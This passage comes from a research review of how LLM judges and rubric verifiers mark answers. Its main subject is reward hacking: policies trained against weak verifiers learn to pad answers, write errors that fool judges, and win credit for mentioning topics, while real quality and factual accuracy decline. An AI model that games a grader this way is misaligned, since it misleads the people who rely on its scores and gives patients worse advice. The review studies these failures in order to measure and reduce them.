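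The related sentences may have caused the false acceptances. If the judge never accepted a claim where Zhu left a gap, it accepted about 16 per cent of the claims replaced by a related sentence (10.4 divided by 0.65). That is the upper limit for their average effect in this test.

The error rate is low partly because the judge is good and partly because the task is easier. Claude Haiku 4.5 was also the best of the seven judges in the study by Chen and colleagues, where it missed 44 per cent of changed claims. Zhu's checklists didn't require it to determine whether a statement was true or supported by the evidence. An answer could also contain a false sentence without being penalised, as long as it included the listed claims. The error rate also depends on how hard the test is. Judges from the same family made almost no mistakes on an earlier, easier version, so Zhu made it harder.

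Matching a final answer to a known one is another narrow task. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJURY*, tested 16 small judges on maths, science and general questions, always with the reference answer in the prompt. The best, Phi-4, was right 89.55 per cent of the time. Overall accuracy can make a judge look better than it is when most of the answers are correct. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the two models that wrote the answers solved 95 and 82 per cent, so a judge that accepted everything would have scored about 89 per cent. Phi-4 scored 98.45 per cent on that set, so it accepted at most one in seven of the wrong answers.

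Laddha and colleagues also compared judges that looked only at the final answer and replied with a single word against the same judges reasoning step by step first. On maths, 8 of the 13 judges tested both ways did better with the quick method. Qwen2.5-3B, for example, fell from 96 to 86 per cent on a varied version of GSM8K when it reasoned first. Either the student's working or the judge's own reasoning may have misled it, since both changed at once. On general questions, reasoning first helped 8 of the 13 judges.

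### People are also swayed by appearance

The Polish committee reported that GPT-4.1's draft looked legitimate at first, even to the committee's members, who found the mistakes when they read it carefully. Someone with less time or legal training might have missed them.

Agreement with human preferences is weak evidence that a judge checks facts. Chen and colleagues trained simple programs to predict which of two answers people had preferred in MT-Bench, using only surface features such as length, punctuation and short strings of letters. The programs were right 67 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A judge could therefore agree with people on two thirds of the pairs without checking any facts. This doesn't prove that people voted on appearance, because longer answers are sometimes better.

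A test can also favour judges that prefer short answers. RewardBench, which tests reward models, keeps its correct answers from being longer on average than its wrong ones, to avoid rewarding a preference for length. As a result, picking the shorter answer is right 60 per cent of the time.

The judges' sensitivity of 32 per cent cannot fairly be compared with the result for the annotators, who recognized the intended change in 246 of 288 edited claims, or 85 per cent. The researchers kept only the edits that most annotators had recognized, which favoured the annotators. The annotators also had both sentences in front of them and were looking for the one that overclaimed.

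### Did the detail hide the error?

Ordinary fault injection changes the error and keeps the detail fixed, so it can't show that the detail hid the error. For that, a study also needs the right answer r and the wrong answer w without the added detail c. The masking effect is then

M = [P(accept w + c) − P(accept w)] − [P(accept r + c) − P(accept r)]

The second bracket allows for detail that makes a judge more generous to every answer, right or wrong.

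Moon and colleagues had all four versions in their test of unused functions. With six functions added, M is about 10 points, but d′, their measure of how well the judge told right programs from wrong ones, hardly changed. The two measures disagree because the judge already accepted 80 per cent of the right programs, and a general rise in leniency can't increase a rate that high as much as it can a lower one. M is therefore most informative when the judge's acceptance rates aren't close to 0 or 100 per cent. Unused code is also a poor substitute for true and relevant facts.

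Li and colleagues padded the wrong explanation but left the right one at its original length. Their test can show that padding can lead judges to choose a wrong explanation, but not whether the padding hid the error or the judges simply preferred longer text.

The wrong final answers in the study by Doddapaneni and colleagues always came with correct working. Giving the judge the same wrong answers without working would show whether it accepts them less often. In Zhu's test, the effect of on-topic text would be isolated by comparing cases where a related sentence fills the place of a missing claim and cases where a gap is left. However, that text replaces a missing claim rather than surrounding a false one.

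Chen and colleagues have released their edited sentences with human labels, which would make them a good starting point for a direct test. One could insert each original sentence and its edited version into otherwise identical paragraphs of true sentences, then measure sensitivity again at the same level of invariance. If the judges noticed fewer changes than they did in the single sentences, the surrounding text would be the likely cause.

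## Why a judge accepts a wrong answer surrounded by true detail

A judge could accept the answer of 95 °C, with its true facts about air pressure and pasta, for at least three reasons. It may rely on how plausible the answer looks, without working out the temperature. It may treat the false figure as a small fault among many true claims. Or it may check only some of the claims and miss the false one. More than one of these explanations could apply to the same judge, but they predict different results and need different remedies.

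### Plausibility in place of verification

*Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) models a judge without a reference answer as a hidden solver, which must be able to answer a question before it can grade other answers to it. This fits a result in *No Free Labels* (2025), where judges without a reference answer agreed closely with experts only on questions the judges could answer themselves.

However, being able to answer a question isn't enough to judge answers to it well, as Zhou (2026) showed with school maths problems in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, wrote four answers to each question and judged them without a reference answer. Zhou then trained it on pairs of its own answers to prefer those it had accepted to those it had rejected. The model had to answer without its usual reasoning, which kept its accuracy low and left plenty of wrong answers to judge.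 A program checked the final answers against the known ones, but the training didn't use the results.

In one of three training runs, the share of answers the judge accepted on 1,319 test problems rose from 72 to 94 per cent, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20 per cent. Zhou then gave the answers to other judges.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted at the start (%) | Wrong answers accepted after training (%) | Lead of right answers over wrong ones, start (points) | Lead after training (points) |
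|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the model itself) | 65 | 91 | 31 | 6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 57 | 77 | 38 | 17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48 | 57 | 27 | 8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76 | 92 | 21 | 5 |
| Panel of three families, all must accept | 44 | 55 | 31 | 9 |

The model had learned to write errors that were also accepted by judges it had never trained against. When the whole panel supplied the reward, it still came to accept 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and Qwen3-14B, which was not on the panel, accepted 85 per cent. When Zhou rewarded matches with the known answer instead, the judge's acceptance rate did not inflate, so training on the judge's verdicts had caused the inflation.

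The size of the problem depends on how often the policy is wrong. Let a be its accuracy, FPR the share of wrong answers the judge accepts, and FNR the share of right answers it rejects. The gap between the acceptance rate and the accuracy is

(1 − a) FPR − a FNR

which can't exceed 1 − a. With an accuracy of 20 per cent the limit is 80 points, and the gap reached about 74. When the model could reason before answering, its accuracy was 84 per cent and the gap only 9 points. The headline result therefore comes from a setting designed to leave a lot of room for error.

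When Zhou told the judge to recompute the answer and reject when unsure, it still accepted 72 per cent of wrong answers. Making the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's reduced this to 1.2 per cent, even though the judge could see the policy's answer throughout. Hiding the policy's answer until the judge had solved the problem worked about as well, and the judge still accepted 97 per cent of right answers. When Zhou used this blind check as the reward, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, but the policy didn't become more accurate.

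Zhou concludes that seeing an answer anchors the judge to it, but the judge may instead usually skip the calculation. Qwen3-4B solved only a fifth of the problems without reasoning, so a judge that writes the right answer 97 per cent of the time must be reasoning substantially first. In a repeat of the experiment with Gemma as the policy, the ordinary judge could write at most 256 tokens (short pieces of text), while the blind solver had 2,048 and could reason. An independent solver that is right 93 per cent of the time should accept at most 7 per cent of wrong answers. A rate of 72 per cent therefore shows that the judge wasn't solving the problems independently, but not whether the visible answer misled its calculation or it never made one.

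Having the judge commit to its own solution first also works only if the judge can solve the problem. In a programming test without any training, a 1.7-billion-parameter judge picked the program it rated best out of 16 for each task. It accepted its picks at a rate 59 points above their true pass rate, and committing to its own solution first widened this gap to 64 points. For an 8-billion-parameter judge, the same step narrowed the gap from 38 to 23 points. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) found a smaller benefit for judges that handle images as well as text. Answering the question first raised their rejection of wrong answers with explanations by 13 per cent, while an instruction to judge conservatively raised it by 25 per cent.

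Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, tested judges in three languages and found that they tended to give wrong answers too much credit. Giving the judges a reference answer changed as many as 85 per cent of their verdicts in some settings, and the changes generally matched a sample of human annotations. The 85 per cent is a maximum, so it is a poor guide to the typical effect.

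Not all judges are generous. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) tested judges on questions about a type of solar cell. Without a reference answer, Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 11 per cent of wrong answers but rejected 31 per cent of right ones. Qwen3-8B accepted 58 per cent of wrong answers and rejected 22 per cent of right ones. A strong judge that can't confirm a figure may reject it even if it looks plausible. In Zhou's programming test, Llama and Mistral judges went from rejecting too much to accepting too much when the prompt became more lenient.

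The main weakness of this evidence on masked errors is that nobody added true facts to a wrong answer. The wrong answers that fooled Qwen3-4B after training were shorter on average than the earlier ones. In the repeat with Gemma, three of five runs showed the same inflation, and there the answers grew longer. Judges clearly accept plausible errors, but these experiments don't establish that detail makes an error plausible.

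### True claims outnumber the false one

A judge may also notice that 95 °C is wrong and still give a high grade, because everything else is right. Some automatic scores work this way by design. *FActScore* (2023) splits an answer into short claims, checks each against a source such as Wikipedia, and reports the share that the source supports:

precision = supported claims / all claims

Every claim has equal weight, an assumption that *OpenFActScore* (2025) spells out. The boiling-point answers then score as follows.

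| Answer | True claims | All claims | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 °C alone | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 95 °C alone | 0 | 1 | 0.00 |
| 95 °C with 3 true facts | 3 | 4 | 0.75 |
| 95 °C with 19 true facts | 19 | 20 | 0.95 |
| 90 °C with 2 true facts and a false date for the Eiffel Tower | 3 | 4 | 0.75 |

If one of an answer's n claims is false, its precision is (n − 1)/n, which approaches 1 as the answer gets longer. So a long answer whose only error is the temperature scores higher than a short one that gets the temperature right but makes one error about Paris.

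Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*. They had GPT-4o write paragraph-long answers to questions with a single answer, such as how many planets the solar system has, and then change the key fact. The answers contained about 22 claims on average, and the false key fact lowered their precision from 82.6 to 76.6 per cent. Making one claim in 22 false would lower precision by about 4.5 points, which is close to the 6-point drop they measured. The false fact probably affected more than one claim in some answers.

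When Wanner and colleagues counted only the claims that a model had labelled vital to the question, precision fell from 72.8 to 48.7 per cent. A stricter rule, which flags an answer if any vital claim is wrong, caught 90 per cent of the altered answers but also flagged 45 per cent of the originals. Some of the flags on the originals may be correct, since a model wrote those answers too.

A model can raise its precision without learning new facts. In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained models to write biographies full of obvious statements (the person exists, the person is famous) or to repeat one safe fact in different words. Ordinary biographies from Mistral 7B had a precision of 54 per cent, compared with 83 per cent for the obvious ones and 78 per cent for the repetitive ones. Even GPT-2, a very weak model by then, reached 82 per cent with obvious statements.

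Their correction selects claims before checking them. It never keeps two claims if one implies the other, which removes repetition. It also gives each claim c a weight for how surprising it is, given a list H of things that are true of nearly everyone:

w(c) = −log P(c | H)

A claim with a probability of 0.99 has a weight of about 0.01, while one with a probability of 0.05 has a weight of 3. The program keeps the set of compatible claims with the greatest total weight and leaves out any that H already implies. After this correction, the ordinary biographies scored 50 per cent, the obvious ones 36 per cent and the repetitive ones 22 per cent. GPT-2's obvious biographies fell to 0.7 per cent.

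This filter protects against empty padding, but it would keep the facts about air pressure and cooking because they are informative and distinct. An answer with 19 such facts and the wrong temperature would still score 0.95. Only a measure of importance, like the labels Wanner and colleagues used, addresses that case.

### Precision, detail and relevance in one reward

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, faced the same difficulty when they used claim precision as a training reward. In an early run, they asked who Leon Wildes is. The policy replied that he is an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and went on with many correct facts about immigration law. Their reward for an answer with F supported claims out of T is

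F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μB

The second term rewards detail. B is meant to keep answers relevant, and is 1 if a model judge prefers the answer to one from the model before training, and 0 otherwise. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B with different weights on the terms and averaged the results over six sets of questions. The win rates are based on GPT-4o's judgments.

| Reward | Precision (%) | Supported claims per answer | Wins against the untrained model (%) |
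|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 45.0 | 23.5 | 50.0 |
| Precision only | 69.7 | 30.0 | 43.5 |
| Precision and detail | 74.5 | 38.3 | 36.9 |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1 | 29.0 | 54.4 |
| All three, λ = 0.01 | 67.1 | 32.8 | 51.8 |
| All three, λ = 0.1 | 67.0 | 44.2 | 45.7 |

The reward for precision and detail produced the highest precision, but also the answers that GPT-4o judged worst. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues found that the policy had added true but less relevant general statements. Adding a relevance term to the reward corrected this but lowered precision by a few points. A larger weight on detail then brought the problem back.

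The relevance term doesn't solve the boiling-point case. In the main version, λ is 0 and μ is 0.1. The correct answer alone, "90 °C", gets 1/2 for precision, or 0.60 with the relevance bonus. The wrong answer with 19 true facts gets 19/21, or 0.90, without any bonus. The low score for a bare figure is partly intended, since the reward is meant for questions that need long answers. But a long answer with the right temperature gets 20/21, or 0.95, which is only 0.05 more than the wrong one. The relevance bonus widens that gap only if a model judge detects the error.

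The gains may also depend on the amount of training. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) repeated the method with fewer training steps (400). Precision rose by 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 on general questions, about a tenth of the published gains, and answers became less detailed.

Dilution explains inflated scores when a program averages over claims. It is a weaker explanation when a model judge reads the whole answer and returns one verdict, because there is no evidence that such a judge takes an average. If it did, it should often mention the error without lowering the score for it. But in tests by Doddapaneni and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo's explanations left out most of the errors that hadn't affected its score.

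### A model of limited checking

The third possibility is that the judge would recognize the error if it checked the right claim, but it doesn't check them all. A simple model makes this precise. Suppose an answer has n claims, exactly one of them false, and the judge checks k of them at random without ever making a mistake. It accepts the answer unless it finds an error. The false claim is equally likely to be in any position, so

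P(finds the error) = k/n

If an answer contains one false claim and a judge checks three claims at random, it finds the error with probability 3/4 when the answer has 4 claims and 3/20 when it has 20. To reach 3/4 in the longer answer, it would have to check 15 claims. Real judges don't choose claims at random, but experiments can test this toy model's predictions. The probability of detection should be proportional to the number of claims checked and inversely proportional to the number in the answer. It should also rise with the number of false claims and not depend on where they appear.

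The first prediction has some indirect support. In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025), two open LLMs became gradually worse at identifying harmful sentences as the prompt contained more sentences. But identifying hate speech is a different task from checking facts, and the decline was gentler than the model's.

The evidence goes against the predictions about number and position. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) inserted false statements into the reasoning that accompanied an answer. Almost all the judges then accepted fewer answers, but adding more false statements had no consistent further effect. False statements at the start changed verdicts more than those at the end. If judges check only some claims, they probably favour the early ones. That makes it harder to explain how they would miss a wrong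 temperature in the first sentence.

A limit of three claims is also far too low for some tasks. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, gave judges the transcript of a medical consultation and a clinical note with one error. They measured accuracy as how often a judge scored the flawed note below a correct copy, so a judge that guessed would get 0.5. Each consultation had roughly 25 to 33 core facts. A judge that checked 3 of 25 facts and otherwise guessed would get 0.56. The real judges got 0.79 to 0.94 when the error was an added or altered fact. If they also guessed whenever they hadn't checked the relevant fact, they checked about 15 to 22 of the 25. They got only 0.50 to 0.63 when a fact was missing. Listing the facts in the transcript and checking each one against the note helped most with missing facts.

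The checks are also unlikely to be independent. *Judged in Company* (2026) had five judges assess several items in one prompt. For every judge and all three tasks, replacing the other items in the batch changed more verdicts than rewording the instructions did. A judge that checks 20 claims together may therefore reach different verdicts on some of them than if it checked each alone.

Longer reasoning has mixed effects. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), raising the reasoning effort of GPT-OSS-120B from minimal to very high increased its agreement on which proofs should pass from 72 to 84 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote about four times as much reasoning at its high setting as at its default, but its agreement stayed at 84 per cent. This fits the limited-checking model if Gemini was already checking every step, because extra reasoning would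 have no more steps to check. Its remaining mistakes would then need another explanation. A better test would vary both the number of claims and the reasoning budget. If checking is limited, extra reasoning should help with 20 claims but make little difference with 4.

### Where the explanations disagree

If the judge of the 20-claim answer that gives 95 °C knows enough physics to work out the right figure, the explanations predict different results when a researcher changes the answer or the judge's task.

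| Change | Plausibility | Dilution | Limited checking (3 claims) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine supporting facts become false but stay fluent | Little change | Score falls from 0.95 to 0.50 | Chance of finding an error rises from 15 to 89 per cent |
| The judge writes its own temperature first | It rejects the answer | Score stays at 0.95 | It rejects the answer |
| The judge lists the errors before scoring | The temperature is usually missing | The temperature is listed, but the score stays high | The temperature is missing 85 per cent of the time |
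| The judge can check 15 claims | Little change | No change | Chance of finding the error rises to 75 per cent |
| The same 19 facts accompany the right temperature | Acceptance rises above that of the bare right answer | Score stays at 1 | Acceptance stays the same |

Having the judge write its own answer first separates dilution from the other two explanations, but not those two from each other, because it both removes the influence of the visible answer and directs the judge's effort to the claim that matters. Zhou's result is ambiguous for this reason. Making the supporting facts false is more informative, because it leaves the style unchanged and gives a judge that checks anything many more chances to find a fault.

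The existing results fit plausibility somewhat better than the other two explanations. In the study of reasoning chains, extra false statements had no consistent effect on judges. In the tests by Moon and colleagues, unused functions made a judge accept more correct programs as well as more incorrect ones. But plausibility is the least precise of the three explanations, because almost any accepted error can be called plausible afterwards. A fair test would need a separate measure of plausibility, such as ratings from people who don't know the boiling point, collected before the judge sees the answers.

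## Training against rubrics that count what an answer contains

A judge's occasional mistakes do more harm in training than in testing, because the policy learns from the answers that the judge overrates. Mahmoud and colleagues followed this whole process by training policies against rubric verifiers and checking the answers with better judges. Large developers already train with similar criteria. According to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026), the technical report for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4 describes rubric-guided training data.

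### Why extra text costs almost nothing

As a formula, the rubric grade that Mahmoud and colleagues used as the reward is

R = [Σ w·g over positive weights + Σ |w|·(1 − g) over negative weights] / Σ |w|

where w is a criterion's weight and g is 1 if the verifier marks the criterion as met and 0 if it doesn't. In their data every weight was positive, so the second sum was empty. Rules against errors took the form of wanted properties, such as containing no medically incorrect statements.

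Suppose a rubric has ten criteria of equal weight. Nine are met by mentioning a particular item, and the tenth is met if the answer contains no false statements. An answer with four of the mentions and no errors scores 0.5. The policy then adds a paragraph with two more of the mentions and one false claim. The mentions add 0.2 and the false claim subtracts 0.1, so the score rises to 0.6. A second false claim would not lower the score, because the answer has already failed the tenth criterion. Adding a paragraph with none of the mentions and no errors would not change the score either.

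The team had a model classify 12,956 criteria from the rubrics for 500 questions. Presence-based criteria, which reward an answer for containing something, carried 90.2 per cent of the rubrics' total weight. Absence-based criteria, which check for errors or forbidden content, carried 8.6 per cent. The table shows how often answers met each type of criterion before and after training in medicine with the stronger of two verifiers.

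| Type of criterion | Share of weight (%) | Met before training (%) | Met after training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| States a specific fact | 49.4 | 21.1 | 33.7 |
| Lists several items | 17.9 | 28.0 | 46.1 |
| Style and communication | 11.3 | 54.2 | 59.9 |
| Safety disclaimer | 8.4 | 25.6 | 60.4 |
| Mentions a topic | 3.3 | 35.0 | 58.4 |
| All presence-based | 90.2 | 27.6 | 42.5 |
| Contains no errors | 3.6 | 36.2 | 39.1 |
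| Avoids something forbidden | 5.0 | 59.4 | 53.0 |
| All absence-based | 8.6 | 51.6 | 49.6 |

On a scale of 0 to 100, the gain on presence-based criteria raised the reward by about 13.4 points, and the loss on absence-based criteria lowered it by 0.2. Even if the policy had lost every absence-based mark that the untrained model earned, its reward would have fallen by only 4.4 points, leaving a net gain of 9.

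The largest gain was on safety disclaimers, probably because advice to see a doctor fits almost any medical question. Scores on the criteria for specific facts improved much less, although these criteria carry half the weight. The label "presence-based" doesn't fully fit them, because they also check whether the answer states the fact correctly. For example, one requires the answer to state that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy, so an answer that gets this backwards should fail. But these criteria don't check any other claim in the answer.

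### A weak verifier and a strong one

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions, with rubrics from RubricHub, a public collection. For each subject, they did one training run with a weak verifier (GPT-4o-mini) and one with a strong verifier (GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI), and kept everything else the same. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 marked the same answers against the same rubrics but had no part in the training.

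On the untrained model's answers, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel's majority on 92 per cent of criteria in both medicine and science. GPT-4o-mini agreed on 83 per cent in medicine and 76 per cent in science. Price is still a reason to use a weak verifier. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) also trained against GPT-4o-mini, and reported that their stronger judge cost 20 times as much.

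The team then measured how much of what the policy learned was real. Every 25 training steps, they took the criteria that the verifier newly credited, meaning that it had marked them unmet at the previous check and met at this one. Let N be 1 for such a criterion and 0 otherwise, and let J be 1 if all three panel members reject the credit. The exploitation rate is

E = Σ w·N·J / Σ w·N

If the verifier newly credits criteria worth 100 points and every panel member rejects the credit for criteria worth 39 of those points, the rate is 39 per cent. The measure is conservative because a credit is left out of the rate if even one panel member accepts it.

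| Verifier | Exploitation rate in medicine | Exploitation rate in science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training with the weak verifier, about two thirds or more of the newly credited weight went to things the panel agreed were missing from the answers. The problem also appeared in larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, where the rate in medicine again began near 39 per cent and rose by about 25 points.

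The rise may overstate how fast exploitation grew. Answers vary by chance from one check to the next, so some criteria become "newly credited" without any learning. As real improvement slows, these chance changes make up more of the new credits, and an unreliable verifier will wrongly accept many of them. The reward curves avoid this problem and also show exploitation. In medicine, the scores GPT-4o-mini gave kept rising, while the panel's score for the same answers rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then fell to 0.36. The policy did improve at first, but the verifier's score didn't show when it stopped improving.

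Results were similar on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. With the weak verifier, the policy's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. With the strong verifier, the score peaked at 0.319 and ended at 0.316. Mahmoud and colleagues write that the run with the weak verifier lost 25 per cent of its gain, but their figures give 19 per cent.

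Yang and colleagues found the same divergence in newer Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. For the largest model on hard HealthBench questions, the score given by GPT-4o-mini rose to 72 per cent, while the score given by Claude Sonnet 4.6 peaked at 31 per cent around step 240 and then declined. In science, the score given by Claude fell 22 points from its peak. By the end, GPT-4o-mini rejected at most 3.1 per cent of the criteria that Claude accepted, so nearly all its errors were in the policy's favour.

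The two verifiers look much closer when compared with human experts. On a separate set of answers, Mahmoud and colleagues measured each model's agreement with the experts' marks, giving passes and fails equal weight. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science, GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 and 80.1, and the panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3. The strong verifier was therefore about as good as the panel members, and some of the credits the panel rejected may be reasonable differences of opinion. The gap of four to six points between the verifiers on ordinary answers then became very large in training. Ordinary answers aren't optimized to exploit a verifier's weaknesses, so testing on them is a poor guide to how reliable the verifier will be when answers are.

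Running three frontier models at every check is expensive, so the team also devised a measure that needs no judge, the self-internalization gap. The policy writes answers o with the rubric C in view. The gap is the average, per token, of

log P(o | question) − log P(o | question, C)

This measure is usually negative, and it approaches zero as the policy becomes likely to write the same answers without seeing the rubric. Within each training run, its correlation with the panel's score was 0.91 to 0.97. It also peaked within 100 steps of the score's peak, so it could be used to decide when to stop training.

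In the same work, the untrained model scored 0.75 in medicine when it could see the rubric, while the policy trained with the weak verifier never scored above 0.38 without it. The model could already write most of what the criteria required, but it could not predict what they would be. A policy with that limitation can raise its score by covering more possibilities, which would help explain why the answers grew.

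### Credit for the right topic

Mahmoud and colleagues collected all 53,447 credits that the panel had unanimously rejected. For each, GPT-5.4 read the criterion and the judges' explanations and wrote a sentence explaining why the verifier had failed. A smaller model then sorted the cases into types.

| What the verifier did | Share of wrong credits (%) |
|---|---|
| Accepted one part of a requirement with several parts | 32.9 |
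| Accepted the right topic in place of the precise claim | 21.1 |
| Inferred a claim that the answer never made | 17.9 |
| Accepted a claim without the required reason or contrast | 16.6 |
| Accepted a related but different concept | 8.3 |
| Accepted an incomplete list | 3.1 |

The most common mistake happened even though the instructions told the verifier to reject a criterion unless the answer met every part of it.

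The second type matters most for masked errors. On the criterion about plasma volume, for example, a verifier that checks only the topic will credit a fluent paragraph on how blood changes in pregnancy, even if the paragraph never says which quantity increases more. The policy can usually guess the topic from the question, but it needs knowledge of the subject to state the precise claim. Training against such a verifier therefore rewards well-informed text around a missing or false fact.

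In the boiling-point example, the rubric gives 5 points for a figure near 90 °C and 3 for explaining air pressure. The answer that says 95 °C and explains air pressure correctly addresses both items. A careful verifier gives it only the 3 points for the explanation, while one that checks only whether each topic is mentioned gives it all 8. Zhu's related sentences, which replaced missing claims, may have misled Claude Haiku in a similar way.

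This still doesn't show that the surrounding text hid an error. The team didn't test the verifier on the same false claims without that text, and GPT-4o-mini may have lacked the knowledge to recognize them as false.

The weak verifier gave about seven times as many wrong credits as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that these are basic limits of marking against a rubric. But the similarity may come partly from their method. They told GPT-5.4 that the verifier had been fooled and asked it to describe the failure without mentioning the subject matter. Quite different mistakes can look alike when described so abstractly, and GPT-5.4 had no way to report that the verifier was right.

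### Better by the rubric, worse without it

The strong verifier removed most of the wrong credits, but it didn't ensure good answers. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the trained and untrained models' answers to 500 medical questions, with and without the rubric. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4 per cent when they didn't.

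With ties excluded, 432 questions had a majority winner under both methods. The trained model won with the rubric and lost without it on 304 of them, and the reverse happened on only 8. The judges working without the rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities. The last column gives the change on HealthBench questions, which the model hadn't trained on.

| Quality | Before training | After training | Change | Change on HealthBench |
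|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

All three judges gave the trained model a lower overall rating. Mahmoud and colleagues link the smaller changes on HealthBench to its rubrics, which give 22.5 per cent of their weight to absence-based criteria. The rubrics can't explain the ratings in the table, because neither the training nor these judges used them. A simpler explanation is that answers to HealthBench questions grew less, to 1.7 times their original length instead of 2.8 times.

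The same kinds of model gave both verdicts, so they were able to detect the loss of quality. They detected it when asked about overall quality, but the rubric gave them little opportunity to record it. The rubric did contain some criteria about correctness, and answers met those slightly more often after training (39.1 per cent against 36.2), even though the ratings for factual correctness fell by 0.85. Some of these criteria may concern particular points that the policy got right. The judges may also have checked less carefully for errors because they marked about 26 criteria at once.

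The medical answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters over training with the strong verifier. They also made more factual claims, including more incorrect ones. The team compared answers to the same question at eight points in training, and the table shows how these increases correlated with the share of each type of criterion that the answers met.

| Feature of the answer | Correlation with presence-based criteria | Correlation with absence-based criteria |
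|---|---|---|
| Length | +0.525 | −0.005 |
| Number of claims | +0.439 | +0.004 |
| Number of incorrect claims | +0.204 | −0.078 |
| Share of claims that are incorrect | −0.008 | −0.122 |

Answers that met more presence-based criteria contained more errors, but their individual claims were no more likely to be wrong. The policy seems to have made more mistakes mainly because it made more claims. A precision score such as FActScore's would hardly change, although a patient would read more false statements in the longer answer.

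### How much depends on the judge's instructions

The instructions for the judges without a rubric favoured short answers. The scale for factual correctness was based on the number of errors, with 7 for none and 1 for five or more, so a long answer would score lower than a short one with the same share of errors. The judges also had to score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, fully accurate answer. This is a defensible view of quality, but it penalises the fault that the team expected to find.

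*Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) repeated the training with the same data and starting model but a different verifier. Scores on presence-based criteria rose by 15.0 points and scores on absence-based criteria fell by 3.2, close to the original changes of +14.9 and −2.0. When answers were judged without a rubric, using the same prompt as in the original study, the trained model won only 3.1 per cent of medical comparisons, and its answers had grown from 2,432 to 9,195 characters. In science it won 38.6 per cent, compared with 37.6 per cent in the original study.

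Ryu and colleagues also tried a second prompt from earlier work, and it reversed the result for some models. One variant, trained with added criteria against unneeded or incorrect content, wrote answers averaging 6,748 characters. It beat the untrained model in 21 per cent of medical comparisons under the first prompt and 89 per cent under the second. They did not test ordinary rubric training with the second prompt, so it is unclear whether the main finding would hold under it.

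Physicians' criteria provide a check that doesn't depend on either prompt. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and then scored it on two sets of HealthBench criteria. Its score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on criteria that were specific to each question and similar to those used in training. The other criteria, which physicians had agreed on and training never used, measure whether the answer gets the main decision right for the user. The model's score on these fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

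In one case the user wrote only "My baby has a fever", and the trained model replied with 10,890 characters. The answer failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which was that the advice to seek emergency care not be too wordy or unclear.

These scores came from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and the size of the drop varies by judge. The score fell from 78.0 to 69.8 with a judge from the training verifier's own model family, and from 33.7 to 14.4 with GPT-5.6-luna. The answers got worse on the physicians' criteria according to all three judges.

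The results in other subjects are less clear. When judges compared science answers directly without a rubric, GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in 90 per cent of the pairs where it had a consistent preference, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so in 1 per cent. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded repetition and unhelpful material as a separate criterion, almost none of the trained answers it had preferred passed. It could detect the padding but gave more weight to the fuller coverage. In creative and practical writing, both judges preferred the trained model.

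### Whether the rubric causes the decline

Mahmoud and colleagues call their evidence on rubric design correlational, and it is weaker than the table of correlations makes it look. Comparing answers to the same question removes differences in difficulty, but not the effect of training. Length, claims and presence-based marks all rose during training, so they would correlate even if none affected the others.

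A more direct test is to edit an answer and see how the reward changes. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* ran this test on the untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions. Changes in reward are on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Edit | Change in reward |
|---|---|
| Add relevant content that nobody asked for | +22.7 |
| Name a specific item without discussing it | +7.3 |
| Paraphrase the answer | +1.1 |
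| Recommend an unnecessary high-risk test | +0.3 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 |
| Remove the most important advice | −0.9 |

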